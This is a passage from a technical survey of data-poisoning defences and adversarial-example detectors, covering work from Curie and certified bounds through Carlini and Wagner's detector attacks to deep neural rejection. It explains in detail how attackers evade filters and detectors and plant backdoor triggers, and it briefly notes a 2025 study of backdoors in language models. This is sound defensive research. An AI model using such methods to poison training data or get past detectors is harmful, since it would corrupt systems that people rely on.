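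Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on 2,500 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. With 125 planted images, a linear SVM's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 85.1%, and Curie restored it to 99.0%. On clean data, the filter lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. They describe the method as not very sensitive to *ω*, which their results support only within a range. With 50 planted images, accuracy was 99.2% for *ω* between 1,000 and 5,000, but at 10,000 it fell to 91.7%, below the SVM's 95.7% without a filter.

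In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) correct suspicious labels instead of discarding the points. Their method gives each training point the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label is at least *η*. They set *η* to 0.5 in the main experiments. With two classes, at least half the neighbours always have the most common label, so at this setting the method ignores the point's own label.

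They tested the method against an attack that repeatedly flips whichever label does the most harm and retrains. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error of a linear classifier rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on MNIST images of 1s and 7s. Relabelling brought the error back to roughly its clean level on the breast cancer and spam datasets, and to slightly above it on MNIST. But each training set had only 100 points, and the defender chose *k* using another 100 points that the attacker could not alter.

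Neither group tested its filter against an attack designed to pass it. Laishram and Phoha noted that an attacker would need points that both evade Curie and poison the classifier, and they knew of no such attack. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated points to later work. Coordination is a danger to their method because an attacker who flips most of the labels in one neighbourhood controls the majority vote there, and the method would then change the remaining correct labels.

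### A bound on the remaining damage

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage that any attack can do. Their defender discards every point outside a permitted region *F* and trains a linear classifier on the rest. Let *r* be the number of planted points divided by the number of clean ones. Write *ℓ*(**w**; **x**, *y*) for the hinge loss of a classifier with weights **w** on a point, and *L*(**w**) for its average loss on the clean training data. The argument runs as follows:

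1. If the dataset is large and training penalises large weights, the classifier's average loss on new inputs is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
2. A loss is never negative, so adding the losses on the planted points cannot make the total smaller. The total is therefore an upper limit on the clean loss.
3. Training chooses the classifier with the lowest total, which cannot exceed the total for any other classifier **w**. For that **w**, no planted point can cost more than the worst point in *F*.

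Together these give, for every choice of **w**,

test loss ≲ *L*(**w**) + *r* · max *ℓ*(**w**; **x**, *y*) over all (**x**, *y*) in *F*

The symbol ≲ means the bound holds only approximately. The bound requires both the first step and a filter that keeps the clean points that matter to the classifier. The defender can search for the **w** that minimizes the right-hand side.

The one-dimensional example shows how the bound depends on the filter's limits. The classifier *f*(*x*) = *x* has no loss on clean points at −1 and +1. If the filter allows negative points up to 2 and positive points down to −2, a planted point can have a hinge loss of at most 3. With one planted point for every 20 clean ones, the bound is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. A misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 15% of inputs can be misclassified. If the filter allowed values up to 10 in either direction, the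 largest loss would be 11 and the bound would be 0.55.

Steinhardt and colleagues find the best bound by repeating two steps. They find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current classifier, then adjust the classifier to reduce the loss on that point and on the clean data. The points found this way also form an attack. For a fixed permitted region, the gap between the bound and the training loss this attack causes shrinks as the dataset grows, so the bound does not overstate that loss by much on large datasets.

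They first gave the defender the true class means, which a real defender would not know, and combined the class-mean and slab filters. With 30 planted points for every 100 clean ones (23% of the training set), the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST images of 1s and 7s. It was at most 10% on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by features from a neural network. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

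Text was much easier to poison. For a classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, adding three planted reviews for every 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant features enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart.

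When the defender estimated the class means from the poisoned data, an attack with 30 planted points per 100 clean ones raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. Most of the planted points sat in one place and shifted a class mean far enough to rotate the line along which the slab filter measures distance. Points well outside the original region then passed the filter. With five or fewer planted points per 100 clean ones, the attacker could not move the means far enough, and both datasets remained safe.

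Calculating the bound requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a filter during design, not as a guarantee for a classifier in use. The bound also requires a convex loss, meaning one where training cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest, so it does not cover neural networks.

### Clusters inside the limits

A year later, the same three researchers showed that an attacker could pass all five filters with only three planted points for every 100 clean ones. Koh and colleagues first tried existing attacks that were not designed to evade the filters, and none got through. Their own attacks combine two methods because the filters have different weaknesses.

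An attacker can weaken the nearest-neighbour, singular-value and training-loss filters by placing a small group of poisoned points close together. If six or more points are in almost the same place, each has five close neighbours and passes the nearest-neighbour filter. If the cluster is large enough, its direction becomes one of the main directions of the data, which lowers its score under the singular-value filter. The classifier is also more likely to fit a cluster than a lone outlier, because fitting one of its points fits them all, which lowers their training loss.

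Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can poison a two-class SVM or logistic regression using only two distinct points, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary, without weakening the attack. The proof assumes that the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). For an SVM, a planted point with a positive hinge loss contributes −*y***x** to the gradient of the total loss, so the combined effect of several such points from one class depends only on their sum. The attacker can replace them with the same number of copies of their average, which is inside the region because the region is convex. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

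The class-mean and slab filters are harder to fool in this way, because a few planted points barely move a class mean. But this stability also lets an attacker calculate the filters' limits from the clean data and search only among points within those limits. One of the attacks follows the gradient of the test loss, much like the SVM attack of 2012, and after each step moves every planted point to the nearest position the filters allow.

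A faster attack starts by choosing the classifier that the defender should end up with, which Koh and colleagues call the decoy. It should have a high test error but fit the clean training data well enough that a small amount of poison can make it the best choice. To find candidates, the attacker trains on the clean data plus copies of some test examples with reversed labels. He then looks for a positive point **x**₊ and a negative point **x**₋, planted at rates *r*₊ and *r*₋, that make the gradient of the total loss vanish at the decoy **w**:

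**g** − *r*₊**x**₊ + *r*₋**x**₋ + *λ***w** = 0

Here **g** is the gradient of the clean loss, and *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. When the equation holds and both planted points have a positive hinge loss, training does not move the model away from the decoy. If no permitted points satisfy the equation exactly, the attacker uses those that come closest. He can also use the decoy to check in advance that the planted points will have a low training loss. On the Enron spam dataset, this attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%, compared with 286 minutes for the gradient method.

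Word counts in text data must be whole numbers, and an attacker who rounds fractional counts at random can scatter the cluster of poisoned points or push a point over a filter's limit. Koh and colleagues therefore used a constraint that allows for the rounding, and repeated each rounded point two or three times to keep the cluster together.

They ran each attack against the five filters separately and recorded the lowest resulting error, so an attack had to succeed against all five. The best attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, using about 124 planted emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The gradient attack raised the Dogfish error from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST, in line with the earlier bounds.

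The class-mean filter contributed most to the defence, because without it an attacker could place points arbitrarily far from the class mean. The slab filter lowered the error under attack by a few percentage points. Removing the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters from the test would have made no difference. A stronger penalty on large weights can make a linear classifier harder to evade but could make it easier to poison. A heavily penalised classifier may have to lose accuracy on clean data to fit a few planted points, which a more flexible one can fit without changing its predictions elsewhere.

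Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set, and the training method and its settings. They also assumed that nobody reads the training data. Each planted email is a list of word counts, which may not correspond to anything a person would write. The attack shows that these automatic rules do not guarantee safety, but not how often a real spammer could do the same damage.

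### Which datasets resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested classifiers without filters to find out how much of the resistance to poisoning comes from the data itself. They ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, again with three planted points per 100 clean ones. The attacks usually did about equally well on a given dataset, but results differed widely between datasets. The SVM's error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST digit pairs such as 1 and 7 or 6 and 9, by about 9 points on Dogfish and by more than 30 points on Enron.

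In the 2012 experiments, a single planted image seriously damaged classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, but the training sets were tiny. With thousands of training images, far more poison did much less damage. On Enron, the attacks that had to satisfy Koh and colleagues' filters added about 21 percentage points to the test error, so the filters probably prevented some of the damage but not most.

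A dataset with a low initial error could still be vulnerable to attack. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the remaining dataset was still highly vulnerable. Adult, a standard dataset with a higher initial error, resisted the attacks.

In their explanation, a dataset resists poisoning if its classes are far apart and compact and the region where the attacker may place points is small, all measured along the direction in which the classifier separates the classes. They worked out the best possible attack exactly for normally distributed classes, and proved upper limits on the damage for more general data.

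The nearest-mean example shows how spread and region size interact. The class means are still −1 and +1, new positive inputs are normally distributed around +1, and the attacker plants one negative point among the 20 clean ones. The table gives the share of new positive inputs the classifier misclassifies.

| Standard deviation within the class | No poison | One point at +2 | One point at +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
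| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 19% | 31% |

For the most compact class, the filtered attack moves the threshold through a region with almost no inputs. The unfiltered attack does noticeable harm in every row. A defender can therefore improve resistance with a filter that shrinks the permitted region or with features that separate the classes more clearly, and Suya and colleagues propose both.

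### Changing the answer for one input

Average error is a poor measure of how well a classifier resists poisoning on any particular input. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only training labels and wants one chosen test input to receive a chosen class. The attacker might be a loan applicant who wants the bank's classifier to approve his application. They define the dataset's robustness for that input as the smallest number of labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits every label in the altered dataset and gives the test input the class he wants.

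In one dataset of handwritten digits, changing two of the thousands of training labels from 0 to 4 was enough to make the classifier label a test image of a 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average share of labels that had to be changed to alter a prediction was as low as 3%.

Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether the robustness is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They translated a known hard problem, choosing the fewest nodes in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. Each node becomes a negative training point and each link a positive one. The attacker's target can become negative only if, for every link whose label he leaves unchanged, he relabels at least one of its two nodes. The attack that changes the fewest labels therefore solves the network problem.

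In practice they calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact value for each and add the results. The sum cannot exceed the true value for the whole set, because a classifier that fits the whole altered dataset also fits every part. For the upper bound, they use a modified training procedure to look for a suitable classifier, then count the labels it contradicts.

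The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's training might not find it, so changing that many labels may not be enough. It may also be more than enough, since ordinary training does not have to fit every label. If the classes overlap, some of the counted changes are needed only to make the labels separable by a straight boundary, which a real attacker would not need to do. An actual attack could therefore succeed with fewer changes than the lower end of the range.

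### Random label errors in three simple classifiers

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on the class. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. They replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

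| Dataset | Classifier | No poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

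The random forest's accuracy hardly changed, probably because randomly scattered errors affect different trees and the vote cancels many of them. Its accuracy did not fall steadily as the amount of poison increased, and differences of less than a percentage point on 2,000 test images could be due to chance. Khan and Abusaqer ran each experiment with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

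Random flips are also a much weaker attack than chosen ones, as the 2012 label-flipping experiments showed. The table therefore shows that random forests tolerate careless labelling, but not how they would cope with an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The linear SVM was a poor model to begin with. Its 16% error is more than twice the 7.5% that Koh and colleagues report for a linear SVM trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images.

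### Correct labels and hidden triggers in deep networks

Two images can look different in their pixels but have almost identical representations in the last layers of a deep network. A clean-label attack called feature collision exploits this. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a dog, **t**, as a fish. He starts from an ordinary photograph of a fish, **b**, and looks for an image **x** that minimises

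‖*φ*(**x**) − *φ*(**t**)‖² + *β*‖**x** − **b**‖²

where *φ* is the network's representation and *β* controls how closely **x** must resemble the fish. A person who labels **x** will correctly call it a fish. When the developer trains on it, the boundary shifts to include **x** among the fish, and the dog's photograph, which has nearly the same representation, may move across with it. A filter that works on raw pixels finds an ordinary picture of a fish among other fish, with the right label. A filter on the representation has a better chance, since **x** lies among dogs there. The attack works best when the developer keeps most of a pretrained network fixed, because *φ* then stays as the attacker computed it.

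Khan and Abusaqer planted a backdoor by putting a trigger, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, in the corner of some training images and labelling those images as class 0. With 5% of the training images altered, all three of their classifiers assigned at least 96.7% of test images with the square to class 0, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points. They did not use deep networks or test any filters, but their trigger shows why filtering is difficult. It changes at most 9 of 784 pixels, so it has little effect on the distance between whole images, and once the classifier has learned it, the altered images also have a low training loss. The wrong labels are a better clue, although an attacker can avoid them by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute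 reported in 2025 that, for backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

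## 2016 to 2018: the first classifiers that reject adversarial images, and how they failed

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly, and most did not work. Several groups turned to a task that looked easier, which was to detect unusual images and reject them without having to classify them correctly. If adversarial examples lie far from the training data, a program that models where the training data lie should be able to detect them.

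### OpenMax: distance from the class mean

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed OpenMax to handle images from classes missing from a network's training data. A network trained on ImageNet assigns every picture to one of 1,000 classes. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class and calculates its score from the network's 1,000 class scores, taken just before the network converts them into probabilities.

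These scores form a pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the score for hammerheads, but also those for other sharks, whales and large fish. OpenMax stores the average pattern of each class, taken over the training images that the network classifies correctly. For a new image, it measures the distance to the averages of the ten highest-scoring classes. To decide whether a distance is unusual, it fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the 20 largest distances among that class's own training images. The result is a number *w*ᵢ that is near 0 for a typical member of the class and near 1 for an outlier. The class in place *i* then has its score *v*ᵢ reduced to

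*v*ᵢ (1 − *r*ᵢ *w*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ = (10 − *i*) / 10

and the unknown class receives everything the other classes lose. OpenMax rejects the image if the unknown class comes out on top, or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The algorithm as printed has 1 − *w*ᵢ in place of *w*ᵢ, which would penalise typical images instead of outliers.)

Suppose the top class scores 12 with *w* = 0.95, and the next scores 6 with *w* = 0.5. The top class loses 0.9 × 0.95 × 12 = 10.3 and keeps 1.7. The next loses 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4 and keeps 3.6. The unknown class gets the sum of these losses, 12.7, which is the highest score, so OpenMax rejects the image.

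Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from other classes and 15,000 "fooling images", which are meaningless to people but which a network confidently assigns to a class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the same network did with the best single threshold on its probabilities. Other researchers had made the fooling images to attack ordinary networks, so nobody in this test was attacking OpenMax itself.

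Bendale and Boult did not include adversarial examples in their OpenMax experiments, arguing that the result would depend on which ones they chose. They did show OpenMax rejecting one image of a hammerhead altered to pass as a scuba diver. They expected OpenMax to miss a hammerhead altered to pass as a great white shark, because the two classes have similar patterns of scores. For less similar classes, they thought an attacker would struggle to make the other 999 scores match the target class as well.

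It turned out to be easy. In 2017 Boult and two colleagues attacked OpenMax themselves. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness: Softmax versus Openmax*, used the stored average of the target class as the goal. Their attack follows the gradient of

½‖**t** − **v**(**x**)‖²

where **v**(**x**) is the image's list of scores and **t** is the class average, so it adjusts all 1,000 scores together. They tried to turn each of eight photographs into each of the 999 other classes. When the attack aimed only for a high score in the target class, it succeeded for between 64.5% and 91.0% of the classes, depending on the photograph. When it aimed for the class average, it succeeded for between 97.2% and 100%, with changes that people could hardly see.

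Some of these attacks barely succeeded. The attack stopped as soon as the class changed, and one image of a stingray was classified as a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9%. Rozsa and colleagues also left out OpenMax's threshold on the winning probability, which might have rejected such images. An attacker could respond by moving the image still closer to the class average, but the researchers did not measure how much this would raise the probability.

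### NULL labelling: an extra class for altered images

OpenMax leaves the network as it is. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, instead trained the network to recognise altered images and assign them to an extra class called NULL. They did not want it to reject every slightly unusual image, so the probability it should give to NULL grows with the size of the change. Training has three steps:

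1. Train the network briefly on clean images.
2. Alter validation images one pixel at a time until the network misclassifies them. If 60% of the images give way before a certain share of their pixels has changed, an image with that share changed should get a NULL probability of 0.6.
3. Continue training on a mixture of clean images and newly made adversarial examples, using these probabilities as the correct answers.

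On MNIST, for example, if an altered 7 has a NULL probability of 0.6, its target is 0.6 for NULL, 0.36 for the digit 7 and 0.04 shared among the other nine digits.

Hosseini and colleagues tested two attackers who didn't know the network's parameters. Both had a small set of labelled images (150 for MNIST) with which to build a substitute network, and one could also query the real network. None of their adversarial examples transferred to the real network on MNIST, and fewer than 10% did on a set of German traffic signs. The extra class had little effect on accuracy on clean images, which was 99.46% for MNIST and 97.37% for the traffic signs, so the network rejected at most 0.54% and 2.63% of clean images.

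These results apply to weak attackers, because a substitute trained on about 100 digits is a poor copy of a network trained on 50,000. Hosseini and colleagues did not test an attacker who could compute gradients through the finished network, including its NULL class. Such an attacker could use those gradients to search for inputs that the network assigns to neither the correct class nor NULL.

### Neural rejection on the iCub robot

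*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) studied the iCub, a humanoid research robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network whenever the teacher shows it something new, so it retrains only a small classifier. A fixed network, trained on ImageNet, converts each picture into 4,096 numbers, which the classifier takes as input.

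That classifier was a set of linear SVMs, one per object. Melis and colleagues replaced them with RBF SVMs, whose scores fall as the representation moves away from the training examples, and changed the decision rule:

answer with the highest-scoring class *k* if *f*ₖ(**x**) > 0; otherwise reject

In 2014, a simple RBF network had low confidence in its predictions when they were wrong. Neural rejection applies the same property to a deep network's representation. Raising the rejection threshold above zero rejects more altered images, but also more clean ones.

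The attacker in the test knew the whole system and could compute gradients through both the SVMs and the network. The maximum-confidence attack altered each image, within an L2 limit, to raise a wrong class's score as far as possible above the next-highest score. The data came from 28 objects of seven kinds, such as cups and plates, with 100 training images each.

Without rejection, accuracy fell at a similar rate for linear and RBF SVMs. With rejection, the attacker needed much larger changes in most of the tests to lower accuracy by the same amount. A stricter threshold, which made each SVM reject another 5% of its own class's clean images, improved the result further.

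Small changes to the images raised the rejecting classifier's accuracy. Melis and colleagues suggest that the slightly altered images moved straight into empty regions, where the classifier rejected them, and each rejection counted as a success. The result also points to a weakness in the test, because the attack widened the gap between two scores but its objective did not require the winning score to be above zero. An attack that took the rejection rule into account might have avoided the empty regions.

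### Why the last layer is not enough

Neural rejection can catch an adversarial example only if its representation falls in a blind spot, an empty region of the network's representation space. Melis and colleagues call an example indistinguishable if its representation lies among those of the wrong class. No classifier on top of the network can detect such an example. Larger changes to the iCub images moved their representations out of the blind spots and into the wrong class.

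They also measured how easily an attacker can move a representation. They changed each training image by an L2 distance of 10, once at random and once in the direction an attacker would choose. The random change moved the representation by 0.022 on average, while the chosen change moved it by 2.386, over 100 times as far.

This is hard to avoid because, to classify images, the network reduces 49,152 pixel values to 4,096 numbers and discards most of the differences between one picture of a cup and another. Images that look quite different can therefore share nearly the same representation, as in feature-collision poisoning. The attack on OpenMax exploited the same weakness one layer later, by steering an image's scores towards a class average.

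Melis and colleagues concluded that a defender would have to retrain the network itself, so that small changes to an image cause only small changes to its representation. A defender can also check the earlier layers, where an altered image's representation has had less chance to move towards the wrong class.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours: agreement across layers

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) checked the labels of an image's nearest neighbours in every layer. They reasoned that a misclassified image starts out close to its true class as a picture and ends up among the wrong class in the last layer, so its neighbours in the early layers should have different labels from those in the late ones.

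For each layer, the method finds the 75 training images whose representations are most similar to that of the new image. It then counts, over all layers, the neighbours whose label is not *j*:

*a*(**x**, *j*) = number of neighbours with a label other than *j*

The method checks whether this count is high by comparing it with the counts for 750 held-out images with known labels (850 for the traffic signs). The support for label *j* is the share of held-out images whose count is at least as high. The method outputs the label with the most support and reports that support as the answer's credibility.

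With four layers there are 300 neighbours. Suppose 30 of them have labels other than 7, and 45 of the 750 held-out images each have at least 30 neighbours whose labels differ from the image's own. The label 7 then has a support of 45 / 750, or 6%. If no other label has higher support, the credibility is 6%, and a classifier with a rejection threshold of 10% would reject the image. The threshold also limits false rejections. If new clean images resemble the held-out ones, the classifier rejects at most about 10% of them.

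Papernot and McDaniel first tried three attacks in which the attacker targeted only the network and did not know about the neighbour check. The table gives accuracy for the network and then for deep k-nearest neighbours, with no inputs rejected. SVHN is a set of images of house numbers from Street View.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
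| Iterative gradient sign | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Smallest change that works | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The method recovered most of the adversarial images with the smallest changes, since these had barely crossed the decision boundary and most of their neighbours still had the right label. It recovered few of the images from the iterative attack. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility, often meaning below 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 could also reject up to half of all clean images.

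Papernot and McDaniel then tested an adaptive attacker who knew the training set. For each image, the attacker picked the training example of another class with the most similar first-layer representation and altered the image to match that representation. This changed the classifier's answer for 19.6% of MNIST images with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that many of the successful images had become ambiguous or really did show the new digit. They judged this by eye and did not ask other people to label the images.

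The attack was also indirect, because it matched one layer to one training example and relied on the later layers matching too. A count of neighbours changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a way to use gradient descent against the neighbour check despite this. On MNIST their attack did significantly better than the earlier ones, including Papernot and McDaniel's own, so the 19.6% was an underestimate of the danger.

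### Ten detectors against an attacker who knows about them

The broadest test of the period came from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They took ten detectors from seven recent papers and attacked each with three levels of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge.** The attacker fools the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker makes a white-box attack on the classifier and the detector together.
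- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker makes a gray-box attack, knowing how the defender trained the detector but using a substitute trained on other data.

Their basic attack looks for a small change that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong class *t*:

minimise ‖**x′** − **x**‖² + *c* · max(*Z*₍other₎ − *Z*ₜ, −*κ*)

Here *Z*ₜ is the score of class *t*, *Z*₍other₎ is the highest score among the other classes, and *κ* is the margin by which *Z*ₜ should exceed *Z*₍other₎. The attacker searches for the constant *c* that gives the smallest successful change.

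To attack a separate detector as well, they turned it into an extra class. Let *D*(**x**) be the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. The extra class gets the score

(*D*(**x**) + 1) · maxⱼ *Z*ⱼ(**x**)

If the highest ordinary score is 8 and *D* is 0.5, the extra class scores 12, the highest of all, and the image is rejected. If *D* is −0.5, the extra class scores only 4, so the image keeps its ordinary label. The attacker can now run the basic attack on the combined scores, and any image classified as *t* has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

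For Feinman and colleagues' detector, which measures density, they added a second penalty instead. The detector calculates an image's density by adding up RBF-like similarities between its representation in the last hidden layer and those of training images from the predicted class. The penalty falls to zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images.

The table gives the average L2 change that a perfect-knowledge attacker needed. A larger figure means a better defence.

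| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| Extra class trained on altered images | 2.26 | less than 5% above undefended |
| Separate network that examines the image | 2.31 | less than 5% above undefended |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | not reported | 0.23 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | 3.81 | no protection |
| Disagreement under random dropout | 3.68 | 1.1 |

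The last detector, also by Feinman and colleagues, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags images for which the answers vary. It was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. To beat it on CIFAR-10, an attacker had to change images at least five times as much, though people still could not see the change. On MNIST, the changes needed to beat the last two detectors were becoming visible.

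Several detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know about them. The network that examined inner layers had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but it caught only 81% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. The density detector could not work on CIFAR-10, because the altered image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

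Attackers with limited knowledge usually succeeded too. An attacker who trained his own copy of the extra-class network on half of the MNIST training data fooled the defender's network 98% of the time. This required an average change to the image of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence.

### What the tests taught, and what they left open

One detector relied on a statistical difference between clean and altered MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the images, where the pixels are almost always black in clean images but not in altered ones. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared when they tested on them. They advised designers to test on more than MNIST, use strong iterative attacks, and report detection rates together with false rejection rates, ideally with the latter at 1%. Above all, they advised designers to show that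 an attacker who knows the detector still fails.

Such an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, so a designer who stops after one attempt may overrate the defence. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector with the extra-class method, and the detector still caught 60% of the images because its output varied too widely for any value of *c* to work well. They then looked for images that many randomly thinned networks would all assign to the wrong class, and 98% of these got past the detector.

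The study could not show that every detector must fail. Each attack was tailored to one published detector, and none of the ten detectors was OpenMax, NULL labelling, neural rejection or deep k-nearest neighbours. But the extra-class detector resembles NULL labelling, except that it uses the same target for every altered image, and its failure suggests that NULL labelling would not withstand a white-box attack either. The density detector, which Carlini and Wagner call essentially identical to an RBF SVM, resembles neural rejection. Its results suggest that neural rejection might give some protection on MNIST but little on CIFAR-10.

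There was less evidence about checking several layers. One of the ten detectors placed a linear SVM on each of several layers and rejected an image if any SVM flagged it. It rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so it was useless even without an attack. But its SVMs were linear, and rejecting an image when only one layer's SVM flags it increases false alarms. Deep neural rejection, in 2019, used RBF SVMs instead and trained another to combine their scores.

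## 2019 to 2020: deep neural rejection

Neural rejection fails when an attacker moves an image's last-layer representation in among those of the wrong class. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Angelo Sotgiu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the iCub robot study, tried to fix this by checking several layers at once. Their method, deep neural rejection (DNR), adds SVMs to the network without changing the network itself. Unlike most earlier multi-layer detectors, these SVMs can be trained without adversarial examples.

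### How DNR reaches a decision

A defender builds DNR on top of a trained network in four steps:

1. Choose several layers of the network. Sotgiu and colleagues used three.
2. Fit an RBF SVM to each layer's representation of the training images. Each SVM gives every class a score, so three layers and ten classes yield 30 scores per image.
3. Train another RBF SVM, the combiner, with these 30 scores as its features. It produces a final score *s*ₖ for each class *k*.
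4. Set a rejection threshold *θ*.

For a new image **x**, the rule is

answer with the highest-scoring class *k* if *s*ₖ(**x**) > *θ*; otherwise reject

This amounts to adding a class 0, for rejection, whose score is always *θ*.

The combiner has to be trained on scores for images that the layer SVMs have not seen. An SVM tends to score its own training images too favourably, so a combiner trained on those scores would be fitted to more agreement between layers than occurs on new images. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore split the training images into three parts, trained the layer SVMs on two parts and used them to score the third. They repeated this for each part to get held-out scores for every training image.

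### What the kernel and the earlier layers add

As an image moves away from a class's training examples, an RBF SVM's score for that class falls towards the constant *b*. Any threshold above every class's *b* therefore rejects an image that is far from all the training data.

The combiner takes the 30 scores as inputs, so it measures the distance between the pattern of scores for a new image and the patterns for training images. Suppose a typical 7 scores +1 for the digit 7 in all three layers and −1 for every other digit. An attacker alters a 7 so that the last layer's SVM gives +1 to the digit 1 and −1 to the 7, while the two earlier layers still give the scores typical of a 7. Two of the 30 scores now differ by 2 from the typical pattern for a 7, a squared distance of 8. With *γ* = 1, the similarity to that pattern is exp(−8), or 0.0003. The similarity to the typical pattern for a 1 is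 even smaller, because four scores differ. The combiner therefore gives both digits low scores and rejects the image. This value of *γ* comes from *Deep Neural Rejection*, a tutorial for SecML, the open-source library that the group used. Real scores vary more than in this example, and the layers also give conflicting scores for some clean images.

To avoid rejection, an attacker has to find one set of pixel changes that produces an acceptable pattern across all three layers. The earlier layers should make this harder, because small changes to an image have had less chance to grow there.

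In the experiments, however, DNR checked only fairly late layers. On MNIST, Sotgiu and colleagues used the last three layers of the network. The CIFAR-10 network has seven convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and the earliest representation they used came after the sixth. They chose these layers to keep the number of features reasonable. An attacker could therefore amplify his changes through almost the whole network before DNR first checked them.

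### An attack that allows for rejection

An attacker who ignores the detector may produce images that the combiner rejects, which would make DNR look stronger than it is. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore wrote a white-box attack for it. For an image **x** of true class *y* and a budget *ε*, the attacker solves

minimise Ω(**x′**) = *s*ᵧ(**x′**) − max *s*ⱼ(**x′**) subject to ‖**x** − **x′**‖ ≤ *ε*

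where the maximum covers every class *j* except the true class and class 0. Minimising Ω lowers the true class's score and raises that of its strongest competitor. The table follows an image through a three-class example with *θ* = 0.5, where class 1 is the true class.

| Stage | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | Ω | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Class 1, correct |
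| Partway | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.04 | Reject |
| Final image | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.05 | −0.46 | Class 2, wrong |

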